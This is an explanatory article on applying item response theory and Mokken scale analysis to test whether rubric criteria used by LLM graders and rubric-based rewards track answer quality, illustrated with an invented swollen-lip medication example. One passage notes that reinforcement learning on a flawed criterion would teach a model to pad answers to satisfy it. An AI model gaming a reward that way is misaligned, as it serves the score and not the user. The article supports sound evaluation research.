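# Using item response theory to test whether AI graders' criteria track answer quality

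## Rubric graders and the basic ideas of item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for tests. The models describe the probability that a person answers a question correctly, based on the person's ability and properties of the question, such as its difficulty. Psychometricians developed the theory's foundations in the mid-twentieth century, and large examinations such as the Programme for International Student Assessment now depend on it. More recently, researchers have applied it to tests in which one language model marks another model's answers against a list of criteria. In this setting, the models treat each answer as a test taker and each criterion as a question.

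Such a list is called a rubric, a term from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives a mark for each dimension, such as accuracy or tone. An atomic rubric lists small propositions that an answer either satisfies or does not. Item response theory suits atomic rubrics best, because a yes or no has the same form as a right or wrong answer in an exam.

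### From an answer to a score

A rubric grader is a language model that receives a prompt, an answer to it and a criterion, and returns a verdict, usually pass (1) or fail (0). The template in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is typical. The grader reads the conversation and one criterion, writes an explanation, and then fills in a true-or-false field. It may return "true" only if the answer meets every part of the criterion, except that the answer need not contain every example the criterion introduces with "such as" or "including".

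Some graders judge every criterion in the rubric in a single call. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), instead makes a separate call for each criterion, so three graders and ten criteria take thirty calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes runs in both modes but treats separate calls as the main one. The reason for separate calls is the halo effect, long familiar from human marking, in which a marker who likes one feature of an answer tends to mark up the others too.

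A program then adds up the points. Write y_j for the verdict on criterion j and w_j for its points, which may be negative. The usual score is

score = (sum of w_j × y_j over all criteria) / (sum of the positive w_j)

The medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses this fraction. Rao and Callison-Burch use it too, as do the clinical rubrics of *CLR-voyance* (2026), and both clip the result to between 0 and 1.

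Some benchmarks use such scores. HealthBench, from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. One criterion adds 7 points if the answer "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections"; another subtracts 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The summaries were graded on 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per question, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points.

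Rubric graders are also used in reinforcement learning, where a developer has a model produce several answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per prompt and had GPT-4o-mini grade them. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They also tried a version in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. That version did best, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over ratings given without a rubric. But it doesn't produce the separate verdicts on each criterion that item response theory needs.

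GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini in these examples are prompted graders, meaning general models that follow written instructions. Some developers train a dedicated grader instead, mostly to reduce cost. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a system that writes long research reports, estimates that relying on a large model takes dozens of calls per report. Its developers had a strong model produce scores and explanations, trained a grader on these by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and used that grader as their main source of reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes graders of only 1.7 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the target for each criterion is the median credit from several frontier models, which reduces the effect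 of any one model's quirks. None of these methods fixes a badly chosen criterion, because a grader that copies another model's verdicts perfectly also copies whatever relation those verdicts have to answer quality.

### A running example

Suppose a user started lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, three days ago. Their lips are now swollen, and they ask what is going on. Lisinopril can cause angioedema, a swelling that sometimes spreads to the airway, so the right answer is fairly specific. The table shows a rubric and its verdicts on three answers, all made up.

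| Criterion | Points | Weak answer | Middling answer | Excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care | +9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the tablet as the most likely cause | +8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks about swelling of the tongue or throat | +5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists several possible causes | +4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the user to keep taking the tablet | −8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | −8/26, cut off at 0 | 13/26 = 0.50 | 22/26 = 0.85 |

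The weak answer tells the user to carry on and see how it goes. The middling one lists insect bites, food allergy, dental infection and the new tablet, and adds a sensible warning about breathing. The excellent one goes straight to the tablet.

"Lists several possible causes" is the odd criterion here. Very poor answers rarely pass it because they contain hardly any medical content. Decent answers often pass it. The best answers may well fail it, because their author has worked out which cause matters and sees no use in listing the others. If the excellent answer added a paragraph on insect bites and bad teeth, it would score 26 out of 26 and help the user no more than before, perhaps less. The criterion lowers a good answer's score by four points in a benchmark, and in reinforcement learning it would teach the model to add the unhelpful paragraph.

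A pass on the last row of the rubric, "tells the user to keep taking the tablet", is bad. Its pass rate should therefore fall as answers improve, and a test for falling pass rates would wrongly flag it. Recoding pitfalls before any analysis, so that 1 is always the good outcome, fixes this. The new verdict is 1 minus the old one, and the points change sign. Recoding doesn't change the order of the answers, because a pitfall worth −8 contributes −8y to the sum, and 8(1 − y) is the same quantity plus a constant 8. The three answers now have 0, 21 and 30 points out of 34. Recoding does change the denominator, which affects any comparison between prompts, and very bad answers no longer all score zero.

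When a criterion describes a flaw, flipping a 1 to a 0 after grading is more reliable than rewording the criterion, because a grader may not follow the change in wording. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their pitfalls positively from the start, and *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contains a prompt that rewrites flaws so that meeting a criterion is always good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested graders on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by keeping the answers fixed and reversing the meaning of the criteria, which should have flipped every verdict. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. The true rates could be higher, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor reversals despite a manual check.

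Recoding does not help with the list-of-causes criterion, because reversing a pass rate that rises and then falls produces one that falls and then rises.

### Latent quality and the item response function

Nobody observes the quality of an answer directly. Item response theory assigns each test taker an unobserved number, θ, and treats the responses as noisy evidence about it. For a rubric, θ is the latent quality of the answer. Each criterion has an item response function, which gives the probability of passing the criterion at every value of θ. Test designers usually assume that this function increases (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*). Monotonicity is the slightly weaker property that the function never decreases. If the account above is right, the function for the list-of-causes criterion is not monotonic.

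The standard models make two more assumptions. The first, unidimensionality, is that a single θ lies behind all the criteria. A medical rubric may not meet this assumption, since an answer can be accurate but brusque. Differences in average pass rates don't show whether it holds. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and only 21.6% of those for completeness, but the same gap could appear if both kinds of criterion reflected the same quality and completeness were harder to achieve.

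Local independence means that verdicts on different criteria are independent once θ is fixed. In a mixed set of answers, those that say when to seek emergency care also tend to ask about the throat, because good answers do both. Among answers of equal quality, the two should be unrelated. The probability of a pattern of verdicts is then the product of the probabilities of the individual verdicts. If an answer of a given quality passes one criterion with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, it passes both with probability 0.45. The assumption fails if two criteria cover nearly the same thing, or if a grader that reads the whole rubric at once shows a halo effect.

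The simplest model in common use is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each criterion one number, its difficulty b:

P(pass | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, the chance of passing is one half. All the curves have the same shape, and a harder criterion merely has its curve further to the right. The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steep the curve is:

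P(pass | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Setting a to 1 for every criterion gives the Rasch model back.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) fits the two-parameter model to five yes-or-no criteria for judging whether a document serves a search query, so θ stands for the document's relevance. The criterion "Is its topic clearly related?" has a difficulty of −2.57 and a discrimination of 1.17. The values are 0.71 and 1.16 for "does it answer the question directly?" and 4.12 and 0.69 for "does it treat the topic in depth?" A document with θ = 0.71 passes the topic criterion about 98% of the time, the direct-answer criterion half the time and the depth criterion about 9% of the time, mostly because the criteria differ in difficulty. Discrimination determines how steeply the pass rate rises when θ is near a criterion's difficulty. From one unit below the difficulty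 to one unit above, the pass rate rises from 24% to 76% for a direct answer, but only from 33% to 67% for depth. A verdict on depth is therefore weaker evidence about which of two documents is more relevant, even when θ is near 4.12, where that verdict is most informative.

Some graders award partial credit or marks from 1 to 5. The graded response model covers these, and Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive it from a short story about marking. The grader forms a continuous impression of the answer, equal to θ plus random noise, and the noise is smaller when a is larger. Fixed cut points b_k, in rising order, divide the range of impressions into bands, and the mark is the band into which the impression falls. A mark of at least k therefore means that the impression cleared the cut point b_k, and with logistic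 noise the probability of that is

P(mark ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

The probability of getting exactly mark k is the probability of getting at least k minus the probability of getting at least k + 1. For example, a criterion might have the marks fail, partial and full, with cut points at −1 and 1 and a = 1.5. An answer at θ = 0 then gets at least partial credit with probability 0.82 and full credit with probability 0.18, so it gets exactly partial credit with probability 0.64. With only two marks, there is one cut point and the formula reduces to the two-parameter model. As θ grows, partial credit becomes more likely and then less likely, because better answers get full credit instead. This is not a fault in the criterion, unlike in the list-of-causes example, where the best answers drop back to a fail.

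None of these formulas can produce a hump-shaped curve, because the logistic curve rises everywhere when a is positive and falls everywhere when a is negative. Analysts often force a to be positive, which also rules out falling curves. A hump-shaped criterion would then probably get a low discrimination estimate, as if it were merely uninformative. The monotone homogeneity model, developed by the Dutch methodologist Robert Mokken, drops the logistic formula and requires only that no curve falls, so analysts can test that requirement.

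### Three ways to arrange the data

All of these models start from a table of verdicts. The meaning of θ depends on what the rows and columns represent, and published studies differ on this more than a reader would expect from their shared vocabulary.

In the single-prompt arrangement, the rows are different answers to one prompt and the columns are the criteria of that prompt's rubric. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement and records a 1 when an answer meets a criterion or avoids a pitfall. Here θ is the quality of an answer as that one rubric captures it, so this arrangement most closely fits the question of whether a better answer is more likely to pass. A θ of 1 for the swollen lip has no fixed relation to a θ of 1 for a question about back pain, because the two rubrics share no criteria. (Schmidt and colleagues avoid this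 problem by applying the same five criteria to every query.) The tables are also small. Yazdani and colleagues train with eight answers per prompt, and they found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for every answer in a group, which makes it impossible to tell from that group whether the pass rate for those criteria rises or falls with θ.

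The pooled-systems arrangement has one row per AI system and one column for every criterion of every prompt, as in a benchmark's full results. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) fits logistic and graded response models to such data. Here θ is a system's general ability over the whole collection of tasks, and a rising curve means that more capable systems pass the criterion more often, which doesn't imply that better answers do. If the most capable systems were also the most long-winded, they would list several causes more often than weak systems do, and the curve would rise even if each system's best answers were the ones without the list. The opposite could also happen. This arrangement has many columns but few rows, so estimates of discrimination are unreliable when the leaderboard is short. Local independence is also less plausible, because all the criteria for one prompt apply to the same answer,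 and a single misreading of the prompt can make it fail several of them.

In the repeated-judging arrangement, the rows are answers and the columns are different judges, or different wordings of one judge's instructions, all marking the same thing. Choi and colleagues use four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They describe θ as the genuine quality of the answer, but it is safer to call it whatever the columns have in common. If a judge favours long answers under all four wordings, that bias becomes part of θ, and the fit of the model does not reveal it.

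The graders can also be the test takers, as in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026). In that paper, θ is how good an LLM is at grading, b is how hard a given student's response is to grade, and a "correct" response is a correct grade. The formula is exactly the Rasch model, but θ doesn't measure the quality of the student's work.

### Reliable verdicts and the quality of answers

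The list-of-causes criterion would do very well under repeated judging, because causes are easy to count. Four wordings of the criterion, or four different judges, would pass nearly the same answers, so every curve would rise steeply, and θ would be roughly the number of causes in the answer.

Checks against human experts can have the same gap. In a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the grader can tell whether an answer meets a criterion, but the physicians in such a comparison don't judge whether meeting the criterion makes the answer better. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) regard this as the most important failure,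 in which a rubric is consistent and easy to interpret but measures the wrong thing.

So a grader can apply a criterion with near-perfect reliability even when the best answers fail it more often than mediocre ones. It is an open question whether such criteria can be found from the verdicts alone, with no outside measure of quality.

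## The monotone homogeneity model and what it says about summed scores

Robert Mokken published his model in 1971 for use in social research, where he thought few data sets could support a precise formula. *An Instructional Module on Mokken Scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) quotes his objection that the usual models lead to procedures "too pretentious and intricate for the level of information" in the data. A new rubric for a single question, such as one about a swollen lip, presents a similar problem. No theory predicts that its curves are logistic, and we are unlikely to learn their true shape from eight or sixteen answers per prompt.

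### Three assumptions and no formula

P_j(θ) is the item response function of criterion j after any pitfalls have been recoded. The monotone homogeneity model makes only three assumptions: unidimensionality (there is a single θ), local independence (verdicts are independent once θ is fixed), and monotonicity (no P_j(θ) falls as θ rises).

The Rasch model and the two-parameter model with positive discriminations share these assumptions and add a formula for the curve. In Mokken's model, a curve can stay at 0.1 over most of the range, jump to 0.7 and never reach 1. But θ then gives only the order of the answers. The scale can be stretched or squeezed without changing that order, so it makes no sense to call one answer twice as good as another. The model also has no formula for calculating θ for a particular answer, as Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) point out in *Recognize the Value of the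 Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*.

Without monotonicity, the other two assumptions would not restrict the data. Any table of verdicts satisfies them if each distinct pattern of verdicts gets its own value of θ and each curve is 0 or 1 at that value. Monotonicity rules out this construction. For example, if one answer passes only the first criterion and another passes only the second, the two patterns cannot be placed on a line so that both curves rise.

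Mokken also described a stricter version, the double monotonicity model, in which the curves may not cross. If one criterion is harder than another for weak answers, it must also be harder for excellent ones. This matters when someone wants to rank the items as well as the test takers, as in a children's test that starts with the easiest questions and stops after several failures. A rubric rarely needs this property, because its purpose is to rank answers. An exception would be a rubric with stages, where "level 3" is meant to imply that an answer has also met levels 1 and 2. Crossing is also very common, because two logistic curves with different discriminations always cross somewhere, though possibly at a quality that no real answer has.

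### Covariances between criteria

Nobody can observe P_j(θ), so testing the model means checking its consequences in the table of verdicts. One consequence is that no two criteria have a negative covariance. The covariance of two verdicts y_j and y_k is the share of answers that pass both, minus the share that would pass both if the verdicts were unrelated.

The law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

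Cov(y_j, y_k) = E[Cov(y_j, y_k | θ)] + Cov(P_j(θ), P_k(θ))

The term E[Cov(y_j, y_k | θ)] is the average covariance among answers of equal quality, and local independence makes it zero. What remains is the covariance between the two curves. To find its sign, draw two answers at random, with qualities θ and θ′, and consider the product

[P_j(θ) − P_j(θ′)] × [P_k(θ) − P_k(θ′)]

Both brackets are at least zero when θ is larger and at most zero when θ′ is larger, so their product is never negative. The average of the product equals twice the covariance of the curves, so the covariance is never negative either, a result known as Chebyshev's inequality for covariances.

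*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to look for faulty benchmark questions. The paper starts from a stronger premise, that a model's total score holds all the information about its ability, and derives the Rasch model from it. But the step from curves to covariances uses only local independence and curves that do not fall, so it also applies to Mokken's model. Mokken's scalability coefficients are these covariances, rescaled.

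The implication runs one way. A negative covariance that is too large to be chance refutes the model, but a full set of positive ones does not confirm it. Take three criteria from the swollen-lip rubric, with made-up pass rates for answers of three qualities:

| Criterion | Weak | Middling | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Names the tablet as the most likely cause | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
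| Lists several possible causes | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the three kinds of answer are equally common, the covariance between listing causes and giving the emergency advice is +0.050, because weak answers do neither. The covariance between listing causes and naming the tablet is −0.002, which would take tens of thousands of answers to distinguish from zero. A better model might produce no weak answers, and the two covariances would then be −0.015 and −0.070 respectively. The criterion is the same in both cases, so whether its fault is visible depends on which answers are in the sample.

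The model has stronger consequences than this one. Ligtvoet (2022), in *Incomplete tests of conditional association for the assessment of model assumptions*, notes that checking only pairs of items can miss violations. The strictest property he considers for pass/fail data is conditional association. It requires, among other things, that the covariance between two criteria stay non-negative within any group of answers selected by their verdicts on the other criteria. In the example, among the answers that give the emergency advice, the covariance between listing causes and naming the tablet is −0.044, about twenty times as large as in the full set. Selecting on the emergency criterion removed most of the weak answers without anyone having to identify them.

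A halo effect can also hide a bad criterion. If a good overall impression of an answer makes the grader more likely to pass it on every criterion, the average covariance between criteria among answers of equal quality is positive instead of zero, and this can outweigh a negative covariance between the curves. Two criteria whose pass rates both fall as quality rises also have a positive covariance with each other, because both brackets in Chebyshev's product change sign together.

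Positive covariances also don't show that there is only one latent quality. Truong and colleagues find that, in a model with several abilities, covariances stay positive, to a first approximation, if the abilities are positively correlated and no question favours test takers who have less of any of them. *Inferences of associated latent variables by the observable test scores* (Ligtvoet, 2025) gives a more general result. For example, accuracy and courtesy could be separate qualities of medical answers, but if accurate answers tended to be courteous, the table of verdicts might contain no negative covariances.

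A negative covariance does not show which assumption failed. For example, "answers in under fifty words" and "explains how the tablet causes swelling" might both be more common among good answers but seldom occur together, which would violate local independence.

### Why the total puts answers in order

The main reason to care about the model is a theorem on unweighted totals. If the three assumptions hold for a set of pass/fail criteria, then the number of criteria an answer passes orders the answers stochastically by θ. In symbols, with T for the total and s for any level of quality,

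P(θ > s | T = t) does not fall as t rises.

Sijtsma and colleagues explain that if answers are grouped by total score, the average latent quality of the groups never falls as the total rises, even though nobody can calculate those averages. The theorem does not depend on the shape of the curves or on how common good answers are.

The proof is short enough to sketch. Let o_j be the odds of passing criterion j at quality θ, that is, P_j(θ) / (1 − P_j(θ)). The probability of a total of t is the probability of failing everything, multiplied by a sum S_t. To get S_t, take every possible set of t criteria, multiply the odds within each set, and add up the products. For two criteria, S_0 is 1, S_1 is o_1 + o_2, and S_2 is o_1 × o_2. So a total of 1 is S_1/S_0 = o_1 + o_2 times as likely as a total of 0, and a total of 2 is

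S_2 / S_1 = o_1 × o_2 / (o_1 + o_2) = 1 / (1/o_1 + 1/o_2)

times as likely as a total of 1. Both expressions grow when either of the odds grows. By monotonicity the odds never shrink as θ rises, so each total becomes more likely relative to the one below it. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference: of any two levels of quality, a higher total favours the better one, whatever the odds were beforehand.

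Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, proves the inequality for any number of criteria. Ghurye and Wallace had established the theorem in 1959, but the usual citation is Grayson (1988), *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, whose long proof assumed smooth curves. Huynh's shorter 1994 proof dropped that assumption but relied on an inequality that does not always apply, and Ünlü repaired the proof.

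A small example shows how much the theorem promises. Half of the answers to a prompt are of low quality and half of high quality. Low-quality answers pass criterion A with probability 0.5 and high-quality ones with probability 0.6. For criterion B the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. (These two curves cross, which the theorem allows.)

| Criteria passed | Probability if low quality | Probability if high quality | Chance that the answer is high quality |
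|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Only A | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Only B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The chance that an answer is high quality is 0.17 with a total of 0, 0.47 with a total of 1 (which combines two different patterns), and 0.83 with a total of 2. The chance rises with the total, as the theorem requires, but about one in six answers with full marks is still poor.

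The theorem concerns all answers with a given total and doesn't apply to individual patterns of passes. If we add a third criterion with the same pass rates as A, an answer that passes both weak criteria but not B has a total of 2 and a 0.26 chance of being high quality, while one that passes only B has a total of 1 and a 0.72 chance. The average chance is still higher for answers with a total of 2 than for those with a total of 1, because most of the high-quality answers with a total of 2 have passed B. Zwitser and Maris (2016) showed that in nonparametric models the complete pattern can rank people differently from the total. They saw this as a problem of accountability, since a candidate might reasonably ask why the examiner ignored the better evidence.

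One response is to fit a parametric model and use the full pattern of item scores. To test how much this helps, Sijtsma and colleagues simulated data from the two-parameter model and compared the true θ with the summed score and with an estimate from the fitted model. In many conditions the summed score correlated better with θ, and where it did worse, the difference was small. Errors in estimating the discriminations removed much of the fitted model's advantage. Those errors would be large with only a handful of answers per prompt.

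The total can also remain useful when some criteria are bad. Sijtsma and colleagues describe a result by William Stout in which individual curves may dip as long as the average of all the curves rises steadily. The total, suitably rescaled, then approaches θ as the number of items grows. A HealthBench conversation typically has only about a dozen criteria, which is few for a result that relies on a large number of items. Even if the total ranks current answers fairly well, a model trained on it with reinforcement learning can learn to satisfy the one criterion that rewards the wrong thing.

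### Pass rates and the rest score

The ordering theorem leads to another testable consequence. The rest score R_j is an answer's total over all the criteria except j. Among answers with a rest score of r, the pass rate on criterion j is

P(y_j = 1 | R_j = r) = E[P_j(θ) | R_j = r]

This step needs local independence, which means that once θ is fixed, the other verdicts carry no further information about y_j. The rest score is an unweighted total of pass/fail criteria, so a higher r shifts the distribution of θ upwards. Since the probability of passing criterion j never falls as θ rises, its average cannot fall when this happens. Under the model, the pass rate on any criterion therefore never falls as the rest score rises.

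Checking a criterion against the full total, instead of the rest score, can give false alarms. Suppose good answers pass each of five criteria 99% of the time, poor answers pass each 1% of the time, and every answer has a 50% chance of passing a sixth. The sixth criterion has a flat curve, which the model permits. A total of 1 nearly always means that a poor answer passed only the sixth criterion, so 95% of answers with this total pass it. A total of 5 nearly always means that a good answer failed only the sixth, so just 5% of answers with this total pass it. The pass rate falls only because the total includes the sixth criterion. Junker and Sijtsma show in *Latent and manifest monotonicity in item response models* that such dips can occur in familiar models and get worse as tests get longer, whereas the rest score never produces them when the model holds.

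For the list-of-causes criterion, the rest score reveals a violation of the model that the covariances missed. With equal numbers of weak, middling and excellent answers, and a rest score made up of the other two criteria, the pass rates at rest scores of 0, 1 and 2 are 20%, 52% and 36%. The drop from 52% to 36% contradicts the model. A covariance averages over the whole range of quality, so the rise in the pass rate at the bottom of the range had cancelled out the fall at the top.

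But this implication also holds in only one direction. Suppose that only one answer in fifty is excellent and that the others divide equally between weak and middling. The pass rates become 20%, 55% and 60%, so the criterion passes the check. Most of the answers with the top rest score are now middling ones that happened to name the tablet. The pass rate among excellent answers is still 30%, but there are too few of them to affect the average much. A criterion could therefore pass this check on answers from a weak model and later fail it on answers from a stronger one, even if the rubric and the grader stay the same.

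The finite sample is a further reason for caution, as Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma (2015) discuss in *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors*. The null hypothesis of the standard significance tests is that the pass rate does not fall. These tests can easily miss a real violation, so a result that isn't significant may only mean that there were too few data. Tijmstra and colleagues instead propose Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support a rising pass rate over one that falls somewhere. Bayes factors are more informative, but they still concern the observed pass rates and not the curve itself.

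### When criteria carry different points

Almost no rubric uses the unweighted total. In the example with two criteria, suppose that A is worth 2 points and B is worth 1. An answer's chance of being high quality is then 0.17 at 0 points, 0.76 at 1 point (only B passed), 0.23 at 2 points (only A passed) and 0.83 at 3 points. Answers that pass only A score higher than answers that pass only B but are less likely to be high quality, even though both criteria are monotone and local independence holds.

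Bayes' rule shows why. Passing A multiplies the odds of high quality by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and failing it multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the result on A is weak evidence either way. Passing B multiplies the odds by 4, and failing it divides them by 4. A score designed purely to infer quality would give B about seven times as many points as A. The unweighted total avoids the reversal only because it gives "only A" and "only B" the same score. Unequal points separate the two and can put them in the wrong order.

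Yazdani and colleagues describe the mismatch as one between a criterion's importance, which its points encode, and the evidence a verdict on it provides, which its discrimination measures. The two-parameter logistic model ranks answers by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they pass. Summing rubric points would give the same ranking only if the rubric's author happened to make the points proportional to the discriminations.

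A weaker statement about points is true. Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1997), in *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score*, distinguish between ordering the total by θ and ordering θ by the total. In the first case, the expected score does not fall as quality rises. This holds for any score that never drops when a verdict improves, including a sum with any positive weights. In the example, the expected score is 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2 points for a low-quality answer and 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0 for a high-quality one. Yazdani and colleagues prove the same for rubric rewards, provided that every curve rises. But rubric users usually have the score and want to know the quality, and weighted points do not guarantee the ordering in that direction.

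Positively weighted scores can be used to compare the group of answers above a cutoff with the group below it. Ligtvoet's theorem implies that, for any cutoff, the upper group has at least as large a share of high-quality answers as the lower group. With a cutoff between 1 and 2 points, the shares in the example are 55% and 44%. Someone filtering a large data set can therefore rely on points to some extent, even when the ranking within each group is wrong. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to ranking errors because it compares individual answers to the same prompt. If one answer passes only A and the other only B, the training step favours the one that is probably worse. Over many samples, training still moves in the right direction because the expected score rises with quality, though with more noise than necessary.

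If one answer passes every criterion that another passes and at least one more, it gets more points, and under the model it is at least as likely to be high quality. Summed scores can therefore rank two answers in the wrong order only when each passes a criterion the other fails. In a rubric with a dozen criteria, that may well be most pairs.

A physician might object that advice on when to seek emergency care deserves its nine points because it could save a life, whether or not it helps to predict the rest of the answer. That is reasonable, but it treats the score as an index rather than a measurement. Sijtsma and colleagues compare such scores to a stock exchange index, which summarises the state of a system without measuring any hidden cause of it. An author who takes this view has to defend each weight by saying what the criterion is worth to the user. The ordering theorem and the tests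 for monotonicity are then relevant only where a criterion is supposed to stand for some quality beyond itself.

### Criteria with partial credit

When items allow partial credit, the monotone homogeneity model requires that, for every k, the probability of a mark of k or higher never fall as θ rises. Hemker and colleagues show that the expected total still rises with quality, but that the total again may not order answers by quality. Their counterexample uses the graded response model with equal discriminations and two items marked from 0 to 3. With θ normally distributed around zero, the probability that θ is above average is 0.536 for a total of 2 and 0.464 for a total of 3.

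One of the two items has all its cut points within 0.04 of zero. Test takers almost always get either nothing or full marks on it, so it is practically a pass/fail item worth 3 points. In general, a pass/fail criterion worth several points is a graded criterion on which nobody receives the middle marks.

Of the models Hemker and colleagues compared, only the partial credit model and its special cases guarantee the ordering. In the partial credit model, the chance of getting mark k rather than k − 1 follows a Rasch curve, with the same steepness for every step of every item. Ligtvoet's *An isotonic partial credit model for ordering subjects* (2012) relaxes the formula and keeps the guarantee, but its model is still stricter than Mokken's.

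In practice the failures may be rare. Hemker and colleagues admit that their counterexamples use extreme parameter values. Van der Ark (2005), in *Stochastic Ordering Of the Latent Trait by the Sum Score*, simulated a range of graded models and found that the total can safely be used to rank people under most of them. According to Sijtsma and colleagues, the ranking errors were mainly between neighbouring or nearly neighbouring totals. Van der Ark and Bergsma (2010), in *A Note on Stochastic Ordering of the Latent Trait*, proved that for a broad class of graded models the total at least separates a better group from a worse one at any cutoff.

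This is reassuring for a rubric that marks every criterion as fail, partial or full and adds up the marks, but less so for one whose pass/fail criteria are worth 1 to 10 points. Many criteria in such a rubric give either a large number of points or none, which makes it more like Hemker and colleagues' extreme case than like an ordinary questionnaire.

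## Scalability coefficients: finding criteria that do not fit the scale

A covariance between two criteria is hard to judge on its own, because its maximum depends on how often answers pass each one. If half of all answers pass each criterion, the covariance can reach 0.25. If 90% pass one and 10% pass the other, it cannot exceed 0.01, however strongly the two are related. Mokken's scalability coefficients, written H, express each covariance as a share of its maximum. They are easiest to understand as a count of errors.

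### Guttman errors

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described a perfect scale, on which anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one. A total of 3 on such a scale means the person passed only the three easiest items. Real answers often break this pattern. A Guttman error occurs when an answer passes the harder of two criteria but fails the easier one. The harder criterion is the one that fewer answers in the sample pass.

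Suppose a grader has marked 200 answers to the question about the swollen lip. Criterion i, "says when to seek emergency care", has 140 passes. Criterion j, "names the tablet as the most likely cause", has 80, and criterion k, "lists several possible causes", has 100. For i and j, an error is an answer that names the tablet but leaves out the emergency advice. Sixty answers fail i, and 40% of all answers pass j, so unrelated verdicts would produce about 60 × 0.4 = 24 errors. Only 9 occur. The coefficient for a pair is

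H_ij = 1 − (observed errors) / (expected errors)

which gives 1 − 9/24 = 0.63. A value of 1 means no errors, 0 means as many as chance would produce, and a negative value means more than that.

| Pair | Guttman error | Expected | Observed | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | passes j, fails i | 24 | 9 | 0.63 |
| i and k | passes k, fails i | 30 | 33 | −0.10 |
| k and j | passes j, fails k | 40 | 38 | 0.05 |

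The coefficient for a single criterion adds up the errors from every pair that includes it, and the coefficient for the whole rubric adds up the errors from all pairs:

H_i = 1 − (9 + 33) / (24 + 30) = 0.22

H_j = 1 − (9 + 38) / (24 + 40) = 0.27

H_k = 1 − (33 + 38) / (30 + 40) = −0.01

H = 1 − (9 + 33 + 38) / (24 + 30 + 40) = 0.15

Criteria i and j agree well with each other, but both have low coefficients because more than half of the expected errors for each come from its pair with k. Without k, only the pair of i and j remains, so the coefficients for i, j and the rubric are all 0.63. Deleting every criterion below 0.3 at once would have removed all three. It is safer to remove only the worst criterion and recalculate before deciding whether to remove another. In a rubric of twelve criteria, a single bad one lowers the others' coefficients less, since it affects only one of the eleven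 pairs each belongs to, but four or five bad ones can give the good ones mediocre coefficients.

The covariance between two criteria is exactly the expected errors minus the observed errors, divided by the number of answers. For i and j, it is 15/200 = 0.075. With no errors it would be 24/200 = 0.12, and 0.075/0.12 is again 0.63. A negative H is therefore evidence against the monotone homogeneity model, just as a negative covariance is. In a tutorial on Mokken's methods, Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017) define the coefficient for a single criterion in the same way, as its covariance with the rest score divided by the largest possible value of that covariance.

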